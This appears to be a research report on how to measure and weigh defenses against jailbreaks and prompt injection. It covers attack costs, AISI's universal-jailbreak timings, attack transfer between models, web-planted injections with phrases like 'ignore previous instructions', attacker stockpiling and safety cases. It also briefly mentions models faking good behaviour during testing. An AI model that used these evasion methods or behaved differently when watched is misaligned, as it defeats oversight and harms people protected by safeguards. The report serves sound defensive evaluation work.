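
No universal jailbreaks were found for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so the cost of finding one is censored. Timm and colleagues use the rule of three to report it as more than $14,200. This is a lower bound on the average cost, so a lucky attacker could pay less. The bound is also rough, because it is the same whether or not the attacker screens candidates first, even though screening should make rejecting each failed candidate much cheaper.

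### Tools that make a hard attack cheap

AISI spent months developing the $330 attack on Anthropic's classifiers, and a researcher at a leading AI company took several weeks to reproduce it even with AISI's help. AISI also used accounts exempt from bans, whereas an ordinary attacker sending hundreds of thousands of suspicious queries might soon lose access.

If *D* is the cost of developing an attack, *c* is the cost of running it once, and *N* attackers share it, the average cost for each is

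*D*/*N* + *c*.

Suppose development costs $300,000 and each run costs $330. A lone attacker would pay $300,330, but 1,000 attackers who shared the tool would pay an average of $630. Testers learn mainly about the development cost, *D*, from hours of failed red-teaming, while the danger after a tool spreads depends mostly on the cost per run, *c*. AISI withheld the code and some details for this reason, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have added measures against the attack.

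A measurement of effort can go out of date even if the defense doesn't change, because better tools can make an attack easier. Testers should record the date and the tools the red-teamers had, and repeat the test when a much better tool appears.

### AISI's 40-fold difference

The best-known effort figure comes from AISI's 2025 report, which compares two unnamed models released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to get past the first model's safeguards against biological misuse, using a publicly known attack. Getting past the second model's safeguards required a new attack and took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long. The attacks worked about equally well: the first model complied with 98% of harmful requests and the second with 89%. AISI expects that a novice would have taken far longer to develop the second attack.

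With only one measured time for each model, the size of the difference is very uncertain. Suppose an expert has the same chance of success in every minute of work on a given model. If the two models were equally hard to break, the second would take at least 42 times as long as the first only about 2% of the time. The second model was therefore probably harder to break, but the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of average times runs from about 1.1 to 1,600. On the Common Criteria scale, both attacks would earn zero points for time because each took less than a day.

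It is also unclear how much of the difference reflects progress. A government press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, calls it an improvement "between model generations". AISI's report does not say that the same company made both models, and it found a roughly tenfold difference between two recent models from different companies. For one model, experts needed about five hours to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse but ten minutes for another kind of request. A large gain in one domain may therefore be weak evidence about the rest of a model's safeguards.

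AISI's blog listed no second trends report by late October 2026, but results exist for individual models. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but AISI could not verify the final version. AISI had earlier reported a time of ten minutes for a request outside biology, so developers may have begun to protect domains other than biology better. However, the two times come from different models and requests, so they don't establish a trend.

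AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in the next model, GPT-5.6, in every round of testing before launch, some within hours, according to a blog post by the security company Penligent that cites OpenAI's system card. Yet Timm and colleagues found none in GPT-5.6 Sol with 1,500 combinations of known techniques. OpenAI had fixed the specific attacks that AISI reported, and Timm and colleagues deliberately left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses. Their limit of $14,200 therefore applies to attackers who recombine known techniques, and experts who adapt their attacks may need only a few hours.

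## Whether test attacks predict real attackers

Measurements of attacker effort mostly come from people whom a company or government hired, invited or paid to attack a system. Developers want to know about people who attack it for other reasons, so they need an argument that connects the two groups:

1. The defense resists the testers' attacks.
2. Real attackers use similar methods.
3. Real attackers have similar goals, and similar limits on time, money and access.
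4. Real attackers react to the defense, once they know about it, much as the testers did.
5. Therefore the defense resists real attackers.

If premises 2 to 4 are wrong, tests can understate or overstate how well a defense works in practice. A defense that experts broke in a test may work well against real attackers if most of them copy old jailbreaks. But if a few real attackers are more patient or better equipped than the testers, even a defense that passed every test may fail.

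The mix of attackers also matters, as these invented figures show.

| Attackers | Success without the defense | Success with it |
|---|---|---|
| People who copy public jailbreaks | 40% | 2% |
| People who write their own | 80% | 60% |
| 95% copiers, 5% writers | 42% | 4.9% |
| 50% copiers, 50% writers | 60% | 31% |

The defense's effectiveness against each kind of attacker is the same in both mixes, but it prevents 88% of successful attacks in one mix and 48% in the other. Testers who measure each kind separately can recalculate the benefit for any mix. They still need to know the mix of real attackers, and there is little evidence about it.

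### How far test prompts are from real ones

Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of conversations with language models. The comparison measured similarity in two ways, using the words in each prompt and using sentence embeddings, which represent a text's meaning as a list of numbers.

| Prompts compared | Similarity by words | Similarity by meaning |
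|---|---|---|
| Benchmark prompts with each other | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Benchmark prompts with real queries | 0.057 | 0.055 |

Benchmark prompts resembled each other more than three times as much as they resembled real queries, so the benchmarks don't represent ordinary use. But the real queries were a sample of ordinary use, so, as Kaur acknowledges, the comparison can't be used to judge whether the benchmarks resemble malicious traffic. A request for help with a weapon will look unlike a request for a recipe, whether a researcher or an attacker wrote it. A benchmark could therefore be unlike ordinary queries but similar to real attacks, as its designers intend. To check that similarity, researchers would need a large public collection of real attacks. Kaur knows of none and thinks building one matters more than enlarging the existing benchmarks.

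Without such a collection, testers can't assume that the upper bound from a clean test also holds for real attacks. Suppose a system fails on only one kind of prompt, which makes up 0.001% of the test and 90% of what attackers send. The test would almost certainly find no failures, yet most attacks would succeed.

Benchmark requests may also be too simple. Shukla, Ritik and colleagues argue in *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026) that real attacks require technical detail that most benchmark requests lack. They found that adding this detail made models more likely to comply.

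### What attackers try

Researchers often build attacks by following a model's gradient. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched the AI Incident Database, a public record of harms involving AI, for signs that real attackers do the same. They found no incident that came from such an attack.

They also studied a phishing detector that a cybersecurity company was using to spot fraudulent websites. In July 2022, the detector was uncertain about roughly 9,000 pages, which experts then had to check. The vast majority were unlike anything in the detector's training data. The researchers examined a small subset of the rest and found evasion tricks that had been known for decades.

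This shows that simple tricks can confuse a modern detector, but it doesn't rule out that attackers also use better ones. A page that fooled the detector completely would have received a confident "harmless" rating, so it would not have been among the uncertain cases. Apruzzese and colleagues say they cannot yet prove the claim in their title. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that claim for software that detects network intrusions, but it cites work led by Apruzzese, so it adds little independent evidence.

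Public competitions give a closer view of how people work. In a 2021 contest, teams had to get phishing pages past a detector that they could query but not inspect, using as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The winners submitted last and the third-placed team first. An attack that uses few queries may therefore still take many hours of thought, which is a reason to record both queries and time.

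In the twelve-defense study, too, human participants succeeded where an automated search often failed. But a contest that rewards low query counts discourages automated search, which may partly explain why people did better. Contestants also work to a deadline and, unlike many real attackers, don't risk arrest.

Tests should include automated attacks even though real attackers have rarely been seen using them. Most of Apruzzese and colleagues' evidence predates AI agents that can write and run attacks. AISI's $330 attack, for example, needed no gradients. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that attackers choose simple methods that work. An automated method can become the simple choice once someone packages it as a tool.

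### When attacks transfer between models

An attacker who can't see inside a closed model can develop an attack on an open one and hope that it transfers to the closed one. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) proposes that attacks can transfer if they target a model's input, such as the words of a prompt, but usually don't if they target its internal representations, the lists of numbers into which it converts the input.

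A simple mathematical case shows why. Suppose a network converts an input *x* into a representation *φ*(*x*) and computes its output as

*w* · *φ*(*x*),

where *w* is a list of weights. A second network gives the same output for every input but stores its representations in a rotated form. Changing the input affects both networks equally, because they compute the same function. Adding a change *δ* directly to the representation shifts the first network's output by *w* · *δ*, but shifts the second's by

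*w* · (*Qδ*),

where *Q* is the rotation. If the rotation is random, the second shift is as likely to go in the wrong direction as the right one. For the best attack on the first network, the average size of the shift in the second is about √(2/(π*H*)) of the original, where *H* is the number of values in the representation. With 4,096 values, that is about 1%.

The experimental results are mostly consistent with this. Gupta and colleagues attacked eight open language models with "soft prompts", sequences of numbers fed directly into the model in place of words. The soft prompts rarely worked on any model except the one they were built for. The researchers then took 16 models that accept both images and text, built text attacks on two at a time, and tried these on the other 14. The same attack could succeed 0% of the time on one model and 100% on another. Attacks tended to succeed more often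 when the target was built on the same language model as the two used to develop the attack.

A test that uses only attacks borrowed from other models can make a weak defense look strong. A successful attack with soft prompts, however, is only weak evidence that outsiders who can only type text would succeed.

### What real attackers want

Some attacks work, but real attackers are unlikely to use them. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews attacks that researchers had described as practical or real-world. Its reasons for doubting that an attack poses a risk include that academics carried it out without malice and that it would not have achieved what a real attacker wanted.

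AI companies' threat reports describe some of the goals of real attackers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including espionage, extortion, scams, influence campaigns and the surveillance of dissidents. Anthropic also analyzed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. About two thirds used AI for offensive tools such as malware, according to a law firm's summary, Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026).

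Jailbreak tests often score single answers to plainly harmful questions, but many of these attackers wanted help with long operations whose individual steps may look innocent. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes scammers who used ChatGPT to make their messages more engaging and less obviously written by a non-native speaker. Such requests don't need a jailbreak, so a defense that acts only on jailbreaks would not stop them, however well it did in tests.

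Real attackers may also have fewer constraints than testers assume. One criminal group that Anthropic investigated stole a victim's API key, a code that lets a program use a model, and used it to attack other organizations for about three weeks. If testers assume that every ban forces an attacker to open and pay for a new account, they will overestimate how much a ban hinders attackers.

Threat reports cover only the cases that companies detected, and Anthropic says it chose the most notable of these rather than typical ones. Even if a company reports every case it detects, its reports can understate the share of attackers who are skilled. Suppose 1,000 unskilled and 100 skilled attackers use a model, and the company detects 50% of the unskilled ones but only 5% of the skilled ones. It would report 500 unskilled attackers and five skilled ones, so skilled attackers would make up about 1%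 of the reported cases but about 9% of all attackers.

### Instructions planted on live websites

Prompt injections are easier to count than jailbreaks because attackers sometimes leave them on public web pages. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses for 3,963 typical phrases and added results from two services that scan the internet. After manual checks, they counted 15,387 planted instructions. The table lists their apparent purposes, and one instruction can have several.

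| Apparent purpose | Instructions |
|---|---|
| Disrupting AI systems, for example by making them write nonsense | 8,894 |
| Protecting personal information or copyrighted text | 4,093 |
| Detecting AI visitors | 3,096 |
| Unclear | 2,632 |
| Promoting a product, source or job applicant | 1,521 |
| Stealing data | 13 |

More than three quarters of the prompt injections were in content from the site's own operator, so many of the "attackers" were trying to keep AI systems away from their pages. Tests of prompt injection often concentrate on data theft, which was the rarest purpose among these injections.

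The instructions also rarely worked. Khodayari and colleagues had 13 models summarize pages containing them, in 5,200 trials. Smaller models followed the instructions up to 8% of the time when they received a page as plain text. When the page kept its structure, the rate was between 0.2% and 1.1%.

Google reported similar findings in April 2026 from a scan of the public web. It found many pranks and attempts to promote businesses, a small number of attempts to steal data, and no significant use of the data-theft prompts that researchers had published in 2025. *Fooling AI Agents*, by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, is more alarming. It describes a scam page with hidden text telling an AI advertising reviewer to approve it, though the team knew of no confirmed case of such an attack working. Palo Alto Networks sells protection against these attacks, so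 it benefits if they look serious.

The scans by Google and by Khodayari and colleagues both started from known phrases, which limited what they could find. Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of the instructions they found try to replace the model's current task. That figure is partly a result of the search, since many of the search phrases were versions of "ignore previous instructions". Subtler injections, like those that beat Spotlighting in the twelve-defense study, might not contain any of these phrases. The scans also largely miss emails, private documents and social media.

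Repeated wording is also hard to interpret. In Khodayari and colleagues' data, 54 templates accounted for 95% of the instructions. Four of the ten most common templates each appeared on a single host, which suggests one operator repeating the same text. Another appeared on 1,018 hosts, which could mean a shared tool or people copying each other. The security company Forcepoint sees shared templates on different sites as a sign of organized tools, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*.

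Today's planted instructions are an easy test for a defense. The results help estimate current harm, but they could soon be out of date. Google found 32% more malicious instructions in February 2026 than in November 2025, and expects their number and sophistication to grow.

### How attackers react to a defense

Some real attackers adapt quickly. Anthropic describes a suspected Russian espionage group that used AI agents to check whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, to rewrite it until they no longer did. The group's methods resemble an adaptive attack in a test, although it was evading security products on its victims' computers rather than Claude's safeguards. Gavish (2026) similarly warns in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that prompt injection is not a problem developers can solve once and then stop working on.

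Attackers can also react by waiting. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, an essay from July 2026, argues that attackers may save strong jailbreaks for more capable models, so developers may be overestimating their safeguards if they judge them by the attacks they see.

The essay supports this with a simple model. Suppose a jailbreak has a half-life of *h* months, meaning that the chance it still works halves every *h* months. Model capabilities double every *τ* months, and each doubling adds one unit to the value of a successful attack, which is worth one unit today. The expected value of waiting *t* months is then

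2^(−*t*/*h*) × (1 + *t*/*τ*).

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best time to wait,

*h*/ln 2 − *τ*,

or zero if this is negative. The essay takes 4.3 months as the doubling time, from the evaluation group METR's measurements of how long a task models can complete. The table shows what the formula implies for different half-lives.

| Half-life of the jailbreak | Best time to wait | Expected value compared with using it now |
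|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Almost none | 1.0 times |
| 6 months | 4 months | 1.2 times |
| 12 months | 13 months | 1.9 times |
| 24 months | 30 months | 3.4 times |

The conclusion depends mostly on the half-life of jailbreaks, which the essay does not measure. Instead, it cites an estimate that secret software flaws last a median of about five years before someone discovers and discloses them. Jailbreaks may last much less time, because a developer can update a classifier without waiting for customers to install a patch.

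The essay acknowledges two important assumptions. The first is that attackers plan ahead. The essay describes it as reasonably likely that well-funded groups are stockpiling jailbreaks, but offers no direct evidence. The second is that developers strengthen their safeguards when they discover new attacks. But some new models are still vulnerable to very common jailbreaks, and an attacker who expects a jailbreak to keep working after it is used has little reason to save it.

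The formula also leaves out impatience. A criminal may need money now, or expect to be arrested or overtaken by rivals. If such pressures halve the value of a future success every six months, a jailbreak with a half-life of 12 months effectively has a half-life of four months. The optimal wait then falls from 13 months to about six weeks. The argument is therefore more plausible for governments than for ordinary criminals.

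The essay's view is also hard to test, because developers would see few strong attacks whether attackers were holding them back or had none. If strong attacks suddenly appeared after the release of a more capable model, that would favor it. Until then, developers can allow for the possibility that attackers are holding back by testing safeguards with stronger attackers than they have seen in real use.

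### Displacement and deterrence

Attackers who meet a strong defense can move to another model. Suppose 100 people attack a model, and a defense cuts the number who succeed from 40 to 4. If 30 of the 36 people it stopped switch to a competitor's model and half of them succeed there, the total falls only from 40 to 19. The developer would measure 36 prevented successes, but only 21 would be prevented overall. The benefit to society could be larger than that number suggests if the other model is less capable, because each success there might do less harm.

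Attackers seem to be able to switch between AI models easily. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the attackers OpenAI disrupted increasingly appeared to use several models, and the 2026 report of the same name adds that attackers may use different models at different stages of an operation. Neither finding shows that a defense caused the switch, since people also choose models for their price or abilities.

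Deterrence has the opposite effect on the estimate. Some people never try to attack a model because they have heard it is well defended, so they leave no trace in its logs. Live data can make this benefit look like a failure. In this invented example, a defense leads casual attackers to give up and makes experts slightly less successful.

| | Without the defense | With the defense |
|---|---|---|
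| Casual attackers who succeed | 18 of 900 | None try |
| Experts who succeed | 50 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Total who succeed | 68 | 40 |
| Success rate | 6.8% | 40% |

The number of successes falls by 41%, but the success rate rises almost sixfold because only the experts are left. Developers should therefore track the number of successful attacks as well as the rate.

Anthropic's 2026 threat report shows how hard it is to separate these effects. Only one case of misuse it describes involved Claude Fable or the Mythos-class models, and that was distillation (training another model on their answers). In the other cases, attackers used older or smaller Claude models. The newer models' safeguards may have stopped or deterred attacks. Attackers may also have preferred cheaper models, or misused the newer ones without being detected.

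Developers could learn more by adding a defense to different products at different times. If attacks on each product fall when it gets the defense, and not at other times, the defense is probably the cause. To detect whether attackers have moved elsewhere, developers would also need data from the other products and companies they might target.

### Precedents from computer security

Security researchers have met the same problems before. In 1998 and 1999, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory tested intrusion detectors for DARPA, the US military's research agency, by adding attacks to artificial traffic meant to resemble an Air Force base's network. John McHugh objected in 2000 that nobody had shown the artificial traffic to be realistic in the ways that affect false alarms. In 2003, Matthew Mahoney and Philip Chan found that some technical values appeared only in attack traffic because of how the laboratory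 had built the simulation. A detector could score well by learning these values and then fail on a real network. Classifiers that learn to recognize which dataset a jailbreak came from have the same flaw.

Antivirus testers used to scan folders of stored malware and count how many files a product recognized. Companies could tune their products to these collections, and the tests left out protections that act only when someone visits a web page or runs a program. Starting in the late 2000s, testers moved toward live tests, in which a computer running the full product visits web addresses that are spreading malware at the time.

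AI developers could do something similar by collecting new jailbreaks from forums and real traffic every month and running them against the complete system. This would keep the test attacks current, but it would still miss attacks nobody has noticed, including those written for a single target.

Research on software flaws suggests that not every working attack will be used. Jay Jacobs and colleagues found in 2020 that attackers were known to have exploited only about 5% of the flaws published over roughly a decade. Companies can therefore start by fixing the flaws that attackers are most likely to use.

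Attackers may exploit a larger share of known jailbreaks than of known software flaws. Many software flaws affect little-used programs and take skill to exploit, whereas a universal jailbreak for a popular model may require only copying and pasting. Even if the share is low, a single successful attack could be disastrous.

### What bounties and incident counts can show

After release, developers can pay outsiders to report flaws. A valid report proves that a flaw exists and can supply an attack for later tests. Some of the jailbreaks that Zhu and colleagues used came from such reports. If no reports arrive, there may still be flaws that nobody has found, or that someone found but didn't think the reward was worth claiming. For example, an attacker who expects to earn $100,000 from a jailbreak is unlikely to sell it to the developer for $15,000.

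Bounty hunters and criminals can be the same people. Anthropic describes an extortionist who claimed to have collected legitimate bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies they had broken into and extorted. So a steady flow of reports doesn't show that the people sending them report everything they find.

A count of incidents has to be read together with the chance of detecting one. If a company detects each successful attack with probability *d* and has detected none, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound on the number of successes of about

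3/*d*.

The bound is about three successful attacks if the chance of detection is 90%, 30 if it is 10%, and 300 if it is 1%. An increase in reported incidents is just as ambiguous. If a company doubles its chance of detection while the true number of attacks falls by a quarter, the number it reports will rise by 50%.

Developers can estimate the detection rate *d* by having testers attack the live system from ordinary accounts without telling the people who monitor it. If the monitors notice 12 of 40 successful attacks, the estimated rate is 30%, and about ten attacks could have succeeded in a period with no detected incidents. The true number could be higher, because real attackers may work harder than the testers to avoid notice.

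## Deciding whether a defense is worth its cost

To decide whether to use a defense, a developer who knows how many attacks it stops must also weigh the harm those attacks would have done against the defense's false refusals and the computing and staff time it requires. For the worst kinds of misuse, several of these numbers are guesses.

### The AI Security Institute's five principles

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* describes five steps for judging whether a developer's safeguards against misuse are good enough:

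1. **State the requirement.** Developers turn a rule such as "users may not carry out cyberattacks" into a requirement that the safeguards must prevent users from doing so. They also name the attackers they have in mind and any assumptions.
2. **Describe the safeguards.** These can block harmful answers, keep dangerous users out, or keep the other measures effective over time.
3. **Document the evidence.** It can come from red-teaming, existing datasets or automated attacks, and outsiders should gather or review some of it.
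4. **Plan regular retests**, because new jailbreaks can weaken a defense that was strong at release.
5. **Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient.** AISI recommends showing the reasoning to outside reviewers and publishing it, with redactions if necessary.

Anthropic's summary of the "ASL-3" protections for its more capable models gives an example of the first two steps. It names universal jailbreaks as the most concerning threat, then lists the measures against them, including classifiers that block answers in real time and more powerful ones that search for jailbreaks afterwards.

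The order of the steps matters because a developer who gathers evidence first can write a requirement that the results already meet. But the principles don't specify how strong a defense has to be. The AI Security Institute's later post, *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, asks which measurements developers should use and what thresholds they should set, and presents a safety case as one possible answer.

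### From red-team effort to risk

In a safety case, a developer sets out its reasons and evidence for believing that a particular use of a system carries an acceptably low risk. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, write one for a hypothetical developer whose undefended model could help people cause large-scale harm. The attackers are novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. The developer wants to show that the expected harm stays below a chosen limit, and proceeds as follows:

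1. Experts write harmful requests that represent what a novice would need help with.
2. Red-teamers try to get answers, and the developer records how many requests each one fulfills over time. Each answer scores between 0 (useless) and 1 (as helpful as the undefended model's).
3. The developer adds time for account bans. Red-teamers keep their accounts during the test but learn when they would have lost them, and a separate team measures how long it takes to get around the identity checks.
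4. The developer combines the results into an estimate of how long an attacker would need to evade the safeguards for any given number of requests.
5. An "uplift model" converts that time into risk.

The uplift model assumes that safeguards work by slowing attackers down, so that some give up before they succeed. Let *A* be the number of attempts per year, *D* the damage from each success, *p*(*t*) the probability of success after time *t*, and *f*(*t*) the distribution of the time attackers are willing to spend. The expected damage per year is

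*A* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*.

The developer calculates this for a world without the model, with the undefended model, and with the defended one. Only *p*(*t*) changes. If an attacker makes *Q* requests per day, and evading the safeguards for *r* requests takes *E*(*r*) days, then progress that used to take *r*/*Q* days now takes *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days:

*p*(defended, *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*(undefended, *r*/*Q*).

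The invented example below simplifies this by assuming that an attack has a 1% chance of succeeding if the attacker finishes the work, and no chance otherwise. Ten people try each year, and red-teaming suggests that evading the safeguards would take five months.

| | Time needed | Attackers willing to spend that long | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI model | 12 months | 2% | 0.002 |
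| Undefended model | 3 months | 40% | 0.04 |
| Defended model | 8 months | 5% | 0.005 |

The undefended model adds 0.038 successes per year to the existing risk, and the defended one adds 0.003. The safeguards therefore remove about 92% of the risk the model would have added, even though a patient attacker can still get past them.

Clymer and colleagues point out that extreme results are easier to interpret. In the example, the undefended model saves an attacker nine months. If evading the safeguards took longer than that, the attacker would do better without the model, and the model would add no risk however many attackers there were.

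### Updating the estimate after release

The developer in the safety case also has a policy of releasing the model only if the estimated risk is below the limit, continuing to red-team it after release, and fixing or restricting it within one month if the risk is on course to exceed the limit. Red-teamers can search the internet for new jailbreaks and buy them on black markets, as attackers might.

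To check whether one month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly made all the safeguards useless. With their example settings, the risk took three months to cross the limit, because novices still needed time to carry out an attack. They acknowledge that the one-month period is arbitrary and that the approach would fail if someone with a jailbreak could cause a disaster within days.

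### Which inputs developers measure and which they guess

| Input | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Time needed to evade the safeguards | Red-teaming, with expert adjustments for illegal methods that testers can't use |
| Chance of success with the undefended model | Expert estimates based on tests of its abilities |
| Requests an attacker would make per day | Expert estimates based on the same tests |
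| Chance of success without AI | Expert judgment |
| Attempts per year, time attackers would spend, damage per success | Expert judgment |

Red-teaming directly measures only the first input, and the answer can depend heavily on the others. If 20% of attackers in the example would spend eight months on an attack, rather than 5%, the defended model would add 0.018 successes per year. This is six times the earlier estimate, although the red-teaming results would be the same.

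The uplift model also relies on six simplifying assumptions. For example, it assumes the number of attempts per year is fixed, so a famous jailbreak doesn't encourage more people to try. It also assumes that novices make the same requests in the same order whether or not the model has safeguards. Clymer and colleagues say some of these assumptions are false, but that developers can choose values that overstate the risk.

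### Criticisms of safety cases

Clymer and colleagues call their uplift model a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters". They think it is generally better than no model, but they warn that exaggerating every uncertain input could lead developers to "cry wolf" and restrict AI models unnecessarily.

A safety case can also look more certain than it is because it breaks one large claim into many smaller ones. If an argument needs ten independent claims and each is 95% likely, the chance that all ten are true is about 60%. In the example case, the only evidence for several important claims is "expert assessment". Another claim, that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use, rests partly on the view in May 2025 that models could not fake good behavior reliably enough to survive safety testing. Developers would need to recheck that view for today's models, which recognize tests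 more often.

Engineers who work on safety-critical systems have a broader objection. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that safety cases for advanced AI focus too much on whether a finished model is safe to release. Aircraft are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout their design, and test flights are only part of the evidence. The paper also warns of "paper safety", where a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision the company has already made. It connects this to a criticism by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should focus on collecting evidence.

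The misuse safety case partly addresses the first criticism, since its testing continues after release. But it starts from a model that already has the dangerous ability, so it doesn't cover whether the developer should have trained the model differently. The risk of paper safety is harder to remove, because a developer who wants to release a model can usually find plausible values for the guessed inputs that put the estimated risk below the limit. Outside reviewers therefore need to see how the estimate changes with other values.

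### A break-even calculation

The safety case compares the remaining risk with a limit, but it doesn't ask whether the defense is worth its side effects. A simple break-even calculation can. If *b* is the share of queries that the defense wrongly blocks, *C* is the cost of each false refusal, *k* is the computing cost per query, and *H* is the average harm from a failure, the defense is worth using when

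*q* × (*h₀* − *h₁*) × *H* > *b* × *C* + *k*.

Suppose a defense wrongly blocks 0.05% of queries, each false refusal costs $0.10 in wasted time and lost business, and the computing cost is negligible. The defense then costs $50 per million queries. In the running example, it prevents 3.6 failures per million queries, so it pays for itself if the average failure does more than about $14 of harm. If trigger inputs were 10,000 times rarer, the break-even harm per failure would be about $140,000.

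Some inputs affect the result much more than others.

| Change to the illustration | Break-even harm per failure |
|---|---|
| None | $14 |
| Attackers adapt, and the failure rate with the defense rises from 4% to 20% | $25 |
| Computing costs $0.0001 per query | $42 |
| Each false refusal costs $1 | $139 |
| Trigger inputs are 10,000 times rarer | $140,000 |

Adaptive attacks make the defense much weaker, but they raise the break-even value by less than a factor of two. A developer in this position would learn more from a better estimate of how common trigger inputs are than from another round of red-teaming.

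How much a false refusal harms a user depends partly on what happens to the blocked request. Anthropic's Fable 5 passes blocked requests to a less capable model, so many users still get a useful answer. Anthropic later changed the model's biology classifier so that it blocks many fewer harmless requests, according to *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards*. Developers can therefore change both the benefits and the drawbacks of a defense after release.

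A developer choosing how strict to make a defense should compare the extra benefit with the extra cost. Suppose a stricter threshold blocks 0.5% of harmless queries and cuts the failure rate on trigger inputs to 2%. Compared with no defense, the strict version breaks even if each failure does about $130 of harm. But compared with the lenient version, it prevents only 0.2 more failures per million queries and costs $450 more, so the extra strictness breaks even only if each failure does $2,250 of harm. If a failure does $500 of harm, the developer should choose the lenient version, even though the strict one would still be better than no defense.

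### When nobody knows the rate or the harm

For catastrophic misuse, critics can object that the calculation is useless:

1. The decision depends on how common trigger inputs are and how much harm a failure does.
2. Nobody knows either number for something like a biological attack.
3. Therefore the calculation can't support a decision.

Premise 2 is largely true. MIRI's *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), a research nonprofit's response to draft US guidance, similarly argues that threat modeling is too uncertain for developers to apply such guidance reliably. But the conclusion doesn't follow, because a decision may be clear even when the inputs to it are very uncertain.

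One reply is to report the break-even value and let readers compare it with their own estimates. Rearranging the formula puts the unknown quantities on one side and the ones testers can measure or estimate on the other:

*q* × *H* > (*b* × *C* + *k*) / (*h₀* − *h₁*).

In the illustration, the right-hand side is about $0.00014. The defense is therefore worth using when trigger inputs would do more than $139 of harm per million queries if every trigger input caused a failure. People who disagree about the risk can still agree on this threshold.

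The break-even value is also the cost of preventing one failure. If two defenses act on the same trigger inputs and one costs $14 per failure prevented while the other costs $50, a developer who can afford only one should usually choose the first. This comparison doesn't require an estimate of the harm, and the share of trigger inputs affects both defenses equally.

Another reply is to use ranges. If the defense is worthwhile at both ends of every plausible range, the uncertainty doesn't affect the decision. The uplift example gives a second way to estimate the benefit, using the number of attackers instead of the share of queries. At a billion queries a day, false refusals in the illustration would cost about $18 million per year. If the defense prevents 0.035 successful attacks per year, it breaks even when a successful attack does about $520 million of damage. If attempts were 100 times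 rarer, the break-even damage would be $52 billion. A defense against a possible pandemic might be worthwhile in both cases, while one against an attack on a single company might not be in either.

Developers should use the average harm, not the most likely harm. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a typical failure does $1,000 of harm and a 10% chance that it does $10 million. The average is about $1 million, well above the $140,000 break-even value, even though the most likely harm is far below it. This reasoning can justify almost any restriction if someone imagines a large enough disaster, so developers should also apply it to the harm the defense could cause. For example, a false refusal might delay a scientist working on a vaccine.

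### Setting the evidence threshold from the cost of errors

Developers can also ask how much evidence they need, given the cost of being wrong. The earlier example, in which releasing an unsafe model was 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, is one case of a general rule that Kaur derives. Let *L* be the ratio of those two costs. Releasing the model is the better choice when the odds that it is unsafe are below 1/*L*. If those odds were *O* before the test, the test result has to multiply them by no more than

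1 / (*L* × *O*).

The table shows how many prompts in a row a model has to pass to reach this threshold, assuming an unsafe model would fail on 1% of prompts and an acceptable one on 0.5%.

| Cost ratio *L* | Prompts needed, starting from a 50% chance that the model is unsafe | Starting from a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 458 | 21 |
| 100 | 915 | 478 |
| 1,000 | 1,372 | 936 |

Each tenfold increase in the cost ratio adds only about 457 prompts, so a rough guess at the ratio may be good enough. The failure rate matters far more, as the earlier example showed. Developers also have to decide which failure rate counts as unsafe, since the formula doesn't determine that.

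If removing a working defense would be 100 times as bad as keeping a useless one, the developer should keep any defense with more than about a 1% chance of working. An ordinary significance test presumes that a defense has no effect until the data show otherwise. A nonsignificant result may therefore be a poor reason to remove a defense against a disaster if it rarely blocks harmless requests, though it may justify removing one that blocks many.

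### Rating how severe a jailbreak is

An attack success rate counts every success equally, but some jailbreaks are much more dangerous than others. This became a practical problem in June 2026, when the US government applied export controls to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had to suspend both models for all users, but it found in testing that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities. The government lifted the controls on June 30.

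Anthropic concluded that companies and governments had no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak is. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it began drafting a severity scale to help developers decide which jailbreaks to fix first and to help governments decide when to act. The Anthropic draft covers cybersecurity and scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

| Criterion | A high score means |
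|---|---|
| Capability gain | The jailbreak gives attackers abilities well beyond their existing tools |
| Breadth | The same technique works on many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Turning it into a working attack takes little effort or skill with AI models |
| Discoverability | The technique is public or easy to find |

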